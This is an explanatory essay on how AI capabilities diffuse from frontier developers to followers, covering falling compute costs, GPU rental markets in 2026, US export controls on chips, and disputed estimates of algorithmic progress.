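# Why the lead of frontier AI developers erodes: cheaper hardware, leaking methods and mobile engineers

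## The argument and its terms

A frontier developer is a company or institution that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Only a handful exist, and much AI policy depends on their number staying small, since a government can inspect a few companies and a few companies can agree to withhold a dangerous capability. Several writers on AI risk think the number cannot stay small. They argue that computing power is getting cheaper, that anyone with money can rent it, and that training methods spread through departing staff, publication and espionage. Developers who take fewer precautions then build models with the same capabilities. If these writers are right, restricting access to a dangerous capability only delays its spread.

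### What a follower has to obtain

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, which a computer combines with a user's input to produce an answer. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusting the weights a little each time to improve its predictions. Further rounds of training make the model better at following instructions and working through problems step by step, and since late 2024 developers have put far more of their resources into these later rounds. Whoever holds the finished weights can run the model. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the weights.

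Developing a frontier model takes chips, methods, data and skilled staff. The chips are mostly GPUs, processors that do many simple calculations at once. Researchers count these calculations in FLOP (floating-point operations, roughly single additions or multiplications) and call the total for one model its training compute. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (ten million billion billion). The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". Training compute is a useful proxy for what a model can do, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Its *Data on AI Models* estimates that the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each to train, counting only the share of the hardware's working life used for the training run. GPUs account for about half of that cost, and other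 hardware and energy for the rest.

An algorithmic secret is a method that a developer has not published and that makes training cheaper or models better. Methods include the design of the model, the settings of the training run and the recipe for the data. Developers now keep more of these secrets. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. The paper also warns that having many chips does not guarantee success, because spreading one training run over more machines creates bottlenecks, and a developer needs talented people to get around them.

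A follower, meaning a developer trying to repeat what the leader has done, can gather these ingredients and train its own model. It can also use a finished one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the release of open-weight models, lists the shortcuts open to a state agency, a criminal organisation or a rich competitor: stealing the weights, buying access to the model through a middleman, using a comparable model from abroad, or training a model on the answers of the leader's model (distillation). A thief who has the weights needs only enough chips to run the model, not the training budget or the algorithmic secrets. Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more developers or users by any of these routes.

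### Spreading and catching up

In early 2023, only one developer had shown it could train a model on the scale of GPT-4. Epoch AI has since counted more than 30 models of that size. Its *Large-Scale AI Models* records a similar rise at a hundredth of that scale, from two models above 10²³ FLOP in 2017 to 127 by 2024. One company can account for several of these models. To find the GPT-4-scale models, Epoch AI concentrated on seven companies known to have enough hardware, then checked benchmark leaderboards for developers it had missed. The counts rose both because training got cheaper and because followers spent more.

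Still, the ability has clearly spread. The count doesn't show whether anyone has narrowed the gap with the leaders, because the leaders kept advancing. Epoch AI estimates that spending on the largest models grew about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, when a developer matched GPT-4's budget two years late, the leaders would have been spending nearly six times as much.

A leader's lead over a follower, also called the follower's lag, is the time between the day the leader first reaches a capability and the day the follower reaches it. A simple model shows how this lag can stay constant indefinitely even while every capability spreads. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on agreements to restrain AI, models a follower that advances through its own work and through diffusion from the leader, which closes a fixed fraction of the gap between them each month. In an invented example, the leader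 gains 5 points of capability a month, the follower would gain 3 by itself, and diffusion closes a tenth of the gap. The gap then settles at 20 points, because at that distance diffusion supplies the missing 2 points a month and both advance at the same speed. The follower reaches each capability four months after the leader and never catches up. In general, the gap settles at (g − h)/δ, where g is the leader's monthly gain, h is the follower's own monthly gain and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

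*Agreements Have a Clock* calls those four months the calendar lag and distinguishes them from catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. With the numbers above, the catch-up time is nearly five months, because the follower slows down as there is less left to copy. A developer considering a pause needs to know its catch-up time, but release dates give only the calendar lag.

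### The premises

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The cost of repeating a capability falls once someone has reached it, because chips get cheaper and methods get more efficient.
2. Followers can buy or rent the hardware.
3. The methods leak to followers, or followers rediscover them.
4. Some of those who then reach the capability are less careful than the leader.

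Therefore, restricting access to a capability buys time and does not give lasting control over it.

If a model at a certain level can help its user make a biological weapon, the danger arises when a careless developer reaches that level, however far ahead the leader is by then. The lead helps only if the leader can use its better model for defence. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in computer security, where a stronger model might find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, because even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one helped to design.

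The further claim that leaders cannot stay ahead needs another premise, such as that the leader slows down or reaches a point where more capability has little practical use. Handwriting recognition reached such a point in the early 2000s, when programs passed 99 percent accuracy on a standard set of digits and later entrants had very little ground left to make up.

The premises about cost and methods also matter only for a follower that trains its own model, because one that has stolen the weights can use them without paying for the training or knowing how it was done.

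The premise about careless developers is stronger when there are more developers. If each has a one-in-ten chance of being dangerously careless, and the chances are independent, the risk that at least one is dangerously careless rises from 10 percent with one developer to 47 percent with six. The chances are probably not independent, because developers hire from the same pool of people and copy one another's safety practices, so they will tend to be careful or careless together. This lowers the figure for six, but never below 10 percent.

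### Where the argument comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, wrote the argument's best-known line in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Playing on Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, he proposed a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the IQ a person needs to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months.

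Yudkowsky's narrower claim behind the joke is that more computing power lowers the sophistication a person needs to build AI but does not help at all with making it safe. The chapter differs considerably from the modern argument because he thought it most likely that AI would improve in sharp jumps. In one of his scenarios, the first system disables a rival project that is only days behind. A tiny lead is then decisive, and nobody gets the chance to catch up.

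He also described a world where no AI is strong enough to stop researchers from building one system after another, and compared it to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs comes up. He considered this unlikely, but a related point he made has lasted: a plan to halt a technology tends to need everyone's cooperation, so a single defector can defeat it.

*AGI Ruin* (2022) is his list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) will kill everyone. He wrote that GPUs are everywhere and people keep improving and publishing algorithms, so two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful actors held back together, he argued, they would only postpone this deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. His example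 of a careless follower was Facebook's AI research group. He concluded that whoever builds AGI first must use it for some act large enough to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one.

Yudkowsky does not explain how he arrived at two years or five actors. Elsewhere in the same post, he has the follower arriving after six months, one year or three years. The two-year figure is a guess, most fairly read as "soon".

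In 2023, Pilz and colleagues replaced the guess with a model. Cheaper training lets more actors reach a given capability (the access effect) and lets the leaders achieve more for the same money (the performance effect), so capabilities can spread while the biggest spenders stay ahead. In a plainer summary, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, two of the three, Heim and Pilz, explicitly say that this spread does not imply that the leader's advantage erodes. They expect a short "critical period" after a leader develops a capability and before many groups with fewer resources can reproduce it. They think governments may, in some cases, reasonably try to delay that spread, for instance by limiting irresponsible actors' access to computing power.

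Later writers have not always distinguished between the two claims. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues against the "durable lead assumption", the belief that a country which wins the AI race will stay ahead. It reports that the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure, and $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion, yet the best models of the two countries had converged on a public leaderboard. This convergence is evidence about the gap, but it could have happened for reasons that have little to do with the four premises, which could all be true even if the models had not converged.

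*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), however, ties leadership at the frontier to rapidly growing compute. It finds that better methods have their largest effect below the frontier, where they make existing capabilities possible in smaller, cheaper models. It also finds that some of the efficiency gains are proprietary, so methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. If so, premise 1 is better supported than premise 3.

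### Which route matters most

An essay from 2025 goes further than any of these in spelling out how followers catch up. Its author suspects that the know-how for building AGI is already widespread. Techniques tend to be simple once someone has found them, and the author reports having had a plausible research path to general AI in view by 2021, from outside the leading companies. On this account most followers lack only money, chips and the intention, and leaks merely speed them up. The essay ranks the things that speed them up, from the largest effect to the smallest:

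1. theft, leaks or deliberate release of trained models and training algorithms
2. distillation from models that developers offer online, with or without their permission
3. cheaper computing power
4. growing stocks of data from sensors and records
5. technical details in papers and blog posts
6. talk and rumour at conferences and other events
7. experts who move between developers

The author calls the order very rough and offers no measurements for it. The last place is surprising because Pilz and colleagues had written two years earlier that efficiency improvements spread mainly through employees who switch companies, now that frontier developers publish so little. They made this claim in a footnote and gave no data for it either.

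The footnote and the essay disagree partly because they rank different things. The footnote covers only methods, while the essay also counts stolen weights, which provide a finished capability that no engineer could carry in their head. But papers and conference gossip also spread methods, and the essay ranks both above people. The footnote and the essay cannot both be right about that ranking unless publication recovered between 2023 and 2025. Deciding between them requires evidence on theft, publishing and job changes.

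## Access to hardware: buying, renting and smuggling chips

The argument that the lead erodes also depends on chips getting cheaper and being available to any follower with money. This was roughly true until late 2025. In 2026 rental prices rose, small customers struggled to find GPUs at any price, and the United States restricted one way Chinese companies had been renting American chips abroad.

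### How fast computing gets cheaper

Hardware price-performance is the number of computing operations that one dollar buys. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling about every two years between 2006 and 2021. At that pace, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $3 million in ten years, even without better training methods.

Current asking prices give a rough idea of how much more performance per dollar newer chips offer. Nvidia launched the H100, for years the standard GPU for training, in September 2022, and the B300 about three years later. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* of a hardware price index puts the H100 at $40,555 and the B300 at $68,035 per GPU in a new eight-GPU server. US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. National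 Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists about 15,832 TPP for the H100 and 54,000 for the B300. The B300 therefore has 3.4 times the rated performance for 1.7 times the price, or twice as much per dollar. The gain is smaller for training, because the B300's high rating comes from calculations on numbers with very few bits, which suit running models better than training them. Asking prices also vary widely, with the most expensive B300 server on offer costing 1.7 times as much as the cheapest.

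Rents show how the price of computing changes, because an H100 performs the same number of operations in an hour whatever the year. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year H100 contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. The midpoint fell by 44 percent in two and a half years, a rate that would halve the price about every three years. Some of that fall came from the end of the 2023 chip shortage. By April 2026 the range had risen to $2.10 to $2.70, roughly where it had been two years earlier.

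Buyers of some chips did worse than renters. The New Indian Express reports that Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and $16,000 in 2026, so it now delivers little more than half as many operations per dollar. Customers can pay more for computing even while engineers keep improving chips, and the higher price matters more than those improvements to a follower who needs chips this year.

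### How renting works

Two kinds of company rent out most GPUs. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon and Microsoft, run huge general-purpose clouds. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, specialise in GPUs and often borrow heavily to buy them. Both usually quote a price per GPU-hour, but a customer's options depend mostly on how long it will commit. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides the market by length of contract:

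- Under three months, customers get whatever capacity is left over. Providers set a fixed price and seldom change it, so in a shortage the GPUs sell out before the price moves much.
- From three months to about three years, AI start-ups and smaller developers negotiate privately and often pay part of the bill in advance. Most rentals by value involve contracts rather than short-term use.
- Contracts of four or five years go mainly to large AI developers. They book 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, and have a say in the network and storage.

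Large developers want their chips in one place because slow connections would leave expensive GPUs idle during training. Each GPU handles part of the same calculation, and after each small step the GPUs must combine their results before any of them can continue. A company that rented 100,000 GPUs in small lots from hundreds of providers could not efficiently train one large model on them, though it could use them to answer many users' questions, since each question needs only a few chips.

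Connected clusters of that size are rare. The largest cluster of H100-generation chips in State of AI's *Compute Index* is Colossus 1, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, with 200,000 chips. The second largest, at Tesla, has about 66,000. CoreWeave's largest single cluster on the list has 42,000, and Voltage Park, another neocloud, has 24,000. At Hashrate Index's asking price, 100,000 H100s in new servers would cost about $4 billion, excluding the building and power supply.

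Even small clusters can be hard to get. In early 2026, when SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s (a version with more memory), half the providers it asked had nothing left. Some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single eight-GPU servers.

### What a rented training run costs

The cost of a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the scale of GPT-4, depends on the chip's speed, the share of that speed a developer achieves and the rent. The calculation here uses a rent of $2.74 an hour, the mid-October level of an index of completed H100 rentals, as reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

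1. An H100's rating of 15,832 TPP, divided by 16 bits, gives a peak of about 990 trillion operations a second in a number format common in training.
2. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At an assumed utilisation of 40 percent, the H100 performs about 396 trillion useful operations a second.
3. Over the 3,600 seconds in an hour, that comes to about 1.43 × 10¹⁸ operations.
4. Dividing 10²⁴ by that number gives about 700,000 GPU-hours.
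5. At $2.74 each, those hours cost about $1.9 million.

At 30 percent utilisation the bill would be $2.6 million. It covers one successful run and leaves out failed attempts, smaller experiments, data and salaries. Larger runs scale in proportion:

| Training compute | H100-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.7 million | $1.9 million | 29 days | 7 hours |
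| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 million | $19 million | 10 months | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 70 million | $192 million | 8 years | 29 days |

The last column is optimistic, since utilisation tends to drop as clusters grow.

The rise in rental prices hardly matters for the smallest of these runs. The one-year contract price rose from $1.70 to $2.35 between October 2025 and March 2026, which adds less than half a million dollars to the cost. A company that can afford the engineers can probably afford that too, if it can find 1,000 connected GPUs.

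The hourly price understates the cost of renting chips for the largest models. A follower would need about 100,000 connected chips for a month, but customers usually get clusters close to that size by signing four- or five-year contracts. Five years of 100,000 H100s at $2.74 an hour costs $12 billion, and even with a generous discount the bill would be many times the $192 million in the table. So the premise that followers can rent the hardware holds for models at or somewhat below GPT-4's scale but is much weaker at the frontier.

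### The rent rise of 2026

In October, Asianet Newsable and a Russian article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), each gave a set of figures for how much GPU rental prices had risen since January. Both sets came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which used data from Ornn, a company that runs a GPU price index.

| GPU | Rise in Asianet Newsable | Rise in the Russian article |
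|---|---|---|
| H200 | 160% | 143% |
| B200 | 120% | 111% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | about 65% | 73% |
| H100 | 35% | 54% |
| A100 | no figure | 9% |

The Russian article's figures probably come from a second a16z calculation and were mislabelled as the rise in rents. That calculation, mentioned by Asianet Newsable, compared current rents with what they would be if each GPU lost value evenly over six years. Rents were between 9 and 143 percent above that level, exactly the range of the Russian article's figures. The match isn't quite conclusive. If the calculation started from January's rents, every chip's rent would be further above that level than it had risen, which isn't true of the H200 and B200. The calculation may start from some other price. The 35 and 160 percent figures are safer for the rise itself.

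Rental prices still depend heavily on the day. The Korean reporter 정 (2026) writes in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that Ornn's H100 price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, fluctuating between the mid-$2 range and more than $3. According to the Russian article, H100 and B200 rents were at one point in the first quarter about 23 percent below their January level.

In that same quarter, SemiAnalysis saw one-year H100 contract prices jump, but its composite index barely moved, from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026. These measures cover different deals. Ornn uses negotiated transactions, as BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market* explains, and its prices react quickly. SemiAnalysis' composite mixes contract surveys with online prices and gives hyperscalers the most weight, which may be why it is steady. EconoTimes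 reports a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised rates in the week when completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74. Prices can differ more for newer chips. Tunguz's *How Large is the AI Circle?* compares Ornn's B200 price of $8.77 on 20 October with the $5.27 that SpaceX had negotiated for its computing.

The one-year contract price is the best guide to what a small developer pays, and it rose by almost 40 percent in five months. The price data call for some caution, because SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals, and Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that a16z's crypto arm led Ornn's $33 million seed round. Claims by companies that rent out chips call for more caution. The head of Crusoe, a data-centre company, said in October that the H100 rents for more than it did when customers first got it in 2023, according to 고's *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*. But in SemiAnalysis' series, one-year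 contracts were still cheaper in April 2026 than in early 2023.

Chip rents rose because demand outgrew supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that the world's capacity to run models, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. A shortage of memory chips also made servers more expensive and slowed the building of new clusters.

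The shortage hit small customers hardest. Large developers had locked in capacity for years, and SemiAnalysis found them renewing contracts even on old H100s, so those chips never returned to the market and start-ups had to take what was left. For most of 2026, the shortage had the unintended effect of protecting the leaders' position.

Chips may already be getting easier to rent. In late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis note that SpaceX had cut its rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, by as much as 35 percent. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *周末鬼故事多一則？*, reports brokers' accounts of AI companies reselling GPU time they no longer need. The same article notes that the main price indices had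 stayed fairly stable, but those rely mostly on neoclouds and so miss much of the market. If large developers are handing capacity back, followers will find it easier to rent in 2027 than in 2026.

### Export controls and the ways round them

Chinese developers face US export controls as well as the price of chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses sensitive exports, has been tightening its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022. Sellers need a licence to ship such chips to China, and since October 2023 they have also needed one to ship them to a third country for a company headquartered in China. That left Chinese companies with three ways to get advanced computing: smuggling chips, renting them abroad, or designing their own.

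Smuggling usually begins with a legal sale to a company in a third country, and someone then moves the chips on to China. National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as the controls tightened, far above what would be expected from their economies. Many of those chips stayed in the importing countries and served Chinese customers over the internet, so the imports don't measure smuggling. Waters cites more direct evidence, a Bloomberg report in November that banned Blackwell chips had turned up in a data centre in Shanghai. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) mentions Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that the US government reportedly wanted to put on a trade blacklist, though a listing would not prove that its chips had reached China.

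None of these reports gives a number of chips, but black-market prices are some evidence of how well the controls work. The price of banned Nvidia chips in China more than doubled in the first half of 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report that IntuitionLabs cites third-hand. Smugglers were evidently not bringing in enough chips to meet demand. But H200 rents outside China also more than doubled during 2026, so the controls explain only part of the increase, perhaps a small part.

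A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could rent access to one in Malaysia. This was easier than smuggling and, as the US government then applied the law, apparently legal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

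The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, restricts remote access to advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips they know will go to a data centre giving "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a licence. Online shops and social media companies may keep renting chips for their recommendation systems. To make smuggling harder, the rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a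 different exemption.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which National Law Review converts into 758 H100s or 334 B200s. At 40 percent utilisation, a data centre just under the limit could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 39 days. In a year it could come close to 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale of GPT-4, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years. Under the rule, Chinese companies could therefore still use foreign data centres to match the capabilities of a few years ago, but would find it much harder to train frontier models there. They could not avoid the limit by splitting a bigger run between several small data centres, because the rule counts digitally linked facilities as one.

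Another gap is that the rule covers exported chips, so by its wording a Chinese company can still rent any number of GPUs inside the United States, as National Law Review points out. The rule also depends on sellers knowing who their customers' customers are and who owns them. BIS has tried to deal with this by treating a data centre's refusal to answer as a warning sign, and a seller who goes ahead without resolving the matter counts as having known.

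The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS earlier backed a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed them, and WilmerHale notes that Congress has not passed the bill. BIS now also maintains that its 2023 rule already covered some of this renting, a position that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) suggests that the curbs may free up chips for American developers in the short term. If so, the rule would make computing cheaper for the leaders while holding back their Chinese followers.

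Chinese companies can also design their own chips, but they may want a foreign manufacturer to make them because many of the most advanced chip factories are outside China. US rules require manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip is subject to control unless they can show otherwise, and the November rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the designer is Chinese. This check doesn't apply to chips that a company both designs and makes in China. For those, the United States relies on its older controls on chipmaking equipment, which limit the number and quality of advanced chips Chinese factories can make, but not who uses them.

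### Running a finished model

All of this concerns hardware for training. Running a finished model takes far less.

A single H100 would need about 80 years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Producing one token takes only roughly two operations per weight, so a model with 30 billion weights needs about 60 billion operations, which the same chip can do in a tiny fraction of a second. Memory is the tighter limit, because all the weights should fit on the card. A top gaming card has about 32 gigabytes, enough for 16 billion weights stored as 16-bit numbers. Rounding the weights to 4 bits lowers quality somewhat but lets the card hold up to 64 billion, minus the space taken up by the text being processed. A workstation card like the RTX PRO 6000, with 96 gigabytes, holds three times as many.

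Nvidia's V100, a data-centre card nearly ten years old, can still run some medium-sized language models, according to the Russian article on rents. The largest open-weight models, with hundreds of billions of weights, don't fit on a single V100, gaming card or H100. A model with 400 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, so it needs seven gaming cards or three H100s.

Renting is cheap at this scale as well. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) calculates that running an open-weight model on rented GPUs costs between $0.12 and $0.35 per million output tokens if the GPUs are never idle. A small group with occasional questions would pay more per token, because it would rent the hardware by the hour and leave it idle much of the time, but its total bill would still be small. Ornn sells data to companies that own GPUs and has an interest in showing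 that older GPUs stay useful, so its lower figure is best read as a favourable case.

A single card can also do more over time, because better methods fit more capability into fewer weights. Export controls barely restrict this small-scale use, because the November rule applies above the equivalent of 758 H100s and running a stolen model for a few people takes three.

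## The falling cost of repeating a capability

Repeating a capability gets cheaper partly because chips do, but developers have saved more by learning to train models with less computing. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to recognise photographs in the standard ImageNet collection with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If chips double their performance per dollar every two years, they explain a fourfold fall in that cost, and better methods explain the remaining fall of about fiftyfold. Training the language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

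### From dollars to performance

Pilz and colleagues treat training as two conversions. A developer spends i dollars, which buy an amount of training compute b = fₕ(i). The developer's methods then turn the compute into performance, p = fₐ(b). Putting the two together gives

p = fₐ(fₕ(i)).

Here fₕ stands for hardware price-performance and fₐ for software efficiency, meaning how little training compute a given capability needs. Performance is what a test measures directly, such as how well a model predicts the next word. Capabilities, such as writing working code, depend on performance but can appear abruptly and are harder to predict.

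In this model, more money always buys some more performance, and both conversions improve over time. A developer with a fixed budget therefore gets more performance every year (the performance effect), and the budget needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls every year (the access effect). Both effects come from the same shift, because on a graph with spending on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical, moving the rising curve up also moves it to the left.

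Cheaper training doesn't close the gap between developers by itself. When two developers face the same training costs, the one that spends more gets a better-performing model, however far those costs have fallen.

The model assumes constant budgets, equally good methods for everyone, and no access to other people's models. In practice, leaders spend more each year and keep some methods secret, which widens the gap. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, far more than cheaper chips could supply on a constant budget. Open-weight models and theft help followers by giving them access to models that others developed.

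Leaders can also lose their advantage at a performance ceiling like the one in handwriting recognition. Once the leader's model is good enough for the job, cheaper training helps the leader little but still lowers the follower's costs, so the follower catches up. Steeply diminishing returns have a similar effect. Pilz and colleagues also consider a technical ceiling, where a model has learned all it can from its training data, but in the research they cite, this ceiling appeared only in a simplified experiment.

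A leader whose performance has reached a ceiling may still keep its customers, for instance by building its model into a search engine they already use. It may also be able to defend against misuse of weaker models, since it can afford to run more copies of its own model.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Catch-up progress is the factor by which the training compute needed to repeat an existing capability falls each year. Researchers can estimate it from release dates, test scores and rough figures for each model's training compute.

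Progress at the frontier is harder to measure. To know how much new methods have improved the most capable models, researchers need to know how good those models would have been with older methods. Measuring this directly would require training a model with 2012 methods and today's compute. Researchers instead train a series of small models with old methods and extrapolate to larger ones.

A follower can progress faster than the leader did because it knows that the goal is reachable and often has some idea how the leader got there. It can also train on text written by the leader's model, whereas a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from.

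But each good method could be very valuable at the frontier if extra compute brings steeply diminishing returns there. A leader without good methods would then need an enormous amount of compute to make any progress. It is unclear how steeply returns diminish on practical tasks.

### How fast the required compute falls

The standard estimate is that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about threefold a year. It comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, mostly at Epoch AI. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that paper found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year, across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates threefold progress with a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and would have taken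 only about 1,000 in 2024.

The 2024 paper covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later training that has driven much of the recent progress. Its statistical model also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimates.

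*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports a fall of about sixfold. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, go out of date within a few years as models approach full marks, so the researchers first had to put old and new models on one scale. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. A model should score 50 percent when C equals D, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as C increases relative to D. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score.

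They then assumed that C = k × ln(F) + b, where F is training compute, k is how strongly capability responds to compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Models from one family share a recipe and differ mainly in size, so they show the effect of compute alone. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168.
2. With k fixed, the researchers worked out b for each frontier model. It rose by 0.297 a year.
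3. To hold C constant while b rises by 0.297, ln(F) has to fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77. Training compute therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, roughly 6.

The estimate is weakest in its value for k, which has a large effect on the answer but is based on only 12 models. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives a result of fourfold a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it, so their range runs from 1 to 50.

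The equation also gives the size of the gap that remains when training gets cheaper. If two developers use equally good methods and one has a thousand times the compute, their capabilities differ by 0.168 × ln(1,000), or about 1.16, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65). The quality of the methods, b, cancels out, so improving it equally for both raises both developers' capabilities but doesn't change the gap.

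The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The paper uses a simpler method. Scher took scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he selected the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them and drew a line through them. The slope of the line is the rate of catch-up at that level.

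The median slope for models from 2023 to 2025 was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted most was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. After considering other evidence, he estimated 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

Scher checked the trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests. At that rate, the compute needed would fall roughly 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it costs more to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

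### The dispute over MIRI's method

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that MIRI's result depended on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so a later developer could match them with much less compute and without inventing new methods. Shah wanted separate figures for catching up with models like these and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

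Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong but still thought the change in the average was large for so few models. He preferred the median because outliers affect it less.

His complaint about reliability is more convincing. Scher's estimates for individual capability levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and one exceeded 10¹⁶-fold when he included models whose training compute is very uncertain. Such extreme figures can arise when two models reach the same level close together. Grok 3 was the first to reach one level, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, although nobody had discovered a tenfold saving in that week. Scher replied that he didn't trust the exact figures either,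 but that even the low end of his results was generally above the threefold rate he had previously believed.

Shah had other reasons to think the method overstates catch-up. Developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks, test questions leak into the training data, and newer models do more of their computation when answering. He still agreed that threefold was too low. He and Scher then forecast how much less compute it would take in September 2026 to match a DeepSeek model released a year earlier. Scher expected a 20-fold reduction and Shah about 13-fold, so they disagreed much less about the likely rate than about the method.

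### Choosing a figure

In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho reviewed the evidence on how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls. His best guess was tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, though he acknowledged that his answer might vary from day to day. He also compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used about the same training compute. The newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a saving of two- to fivefold a year.

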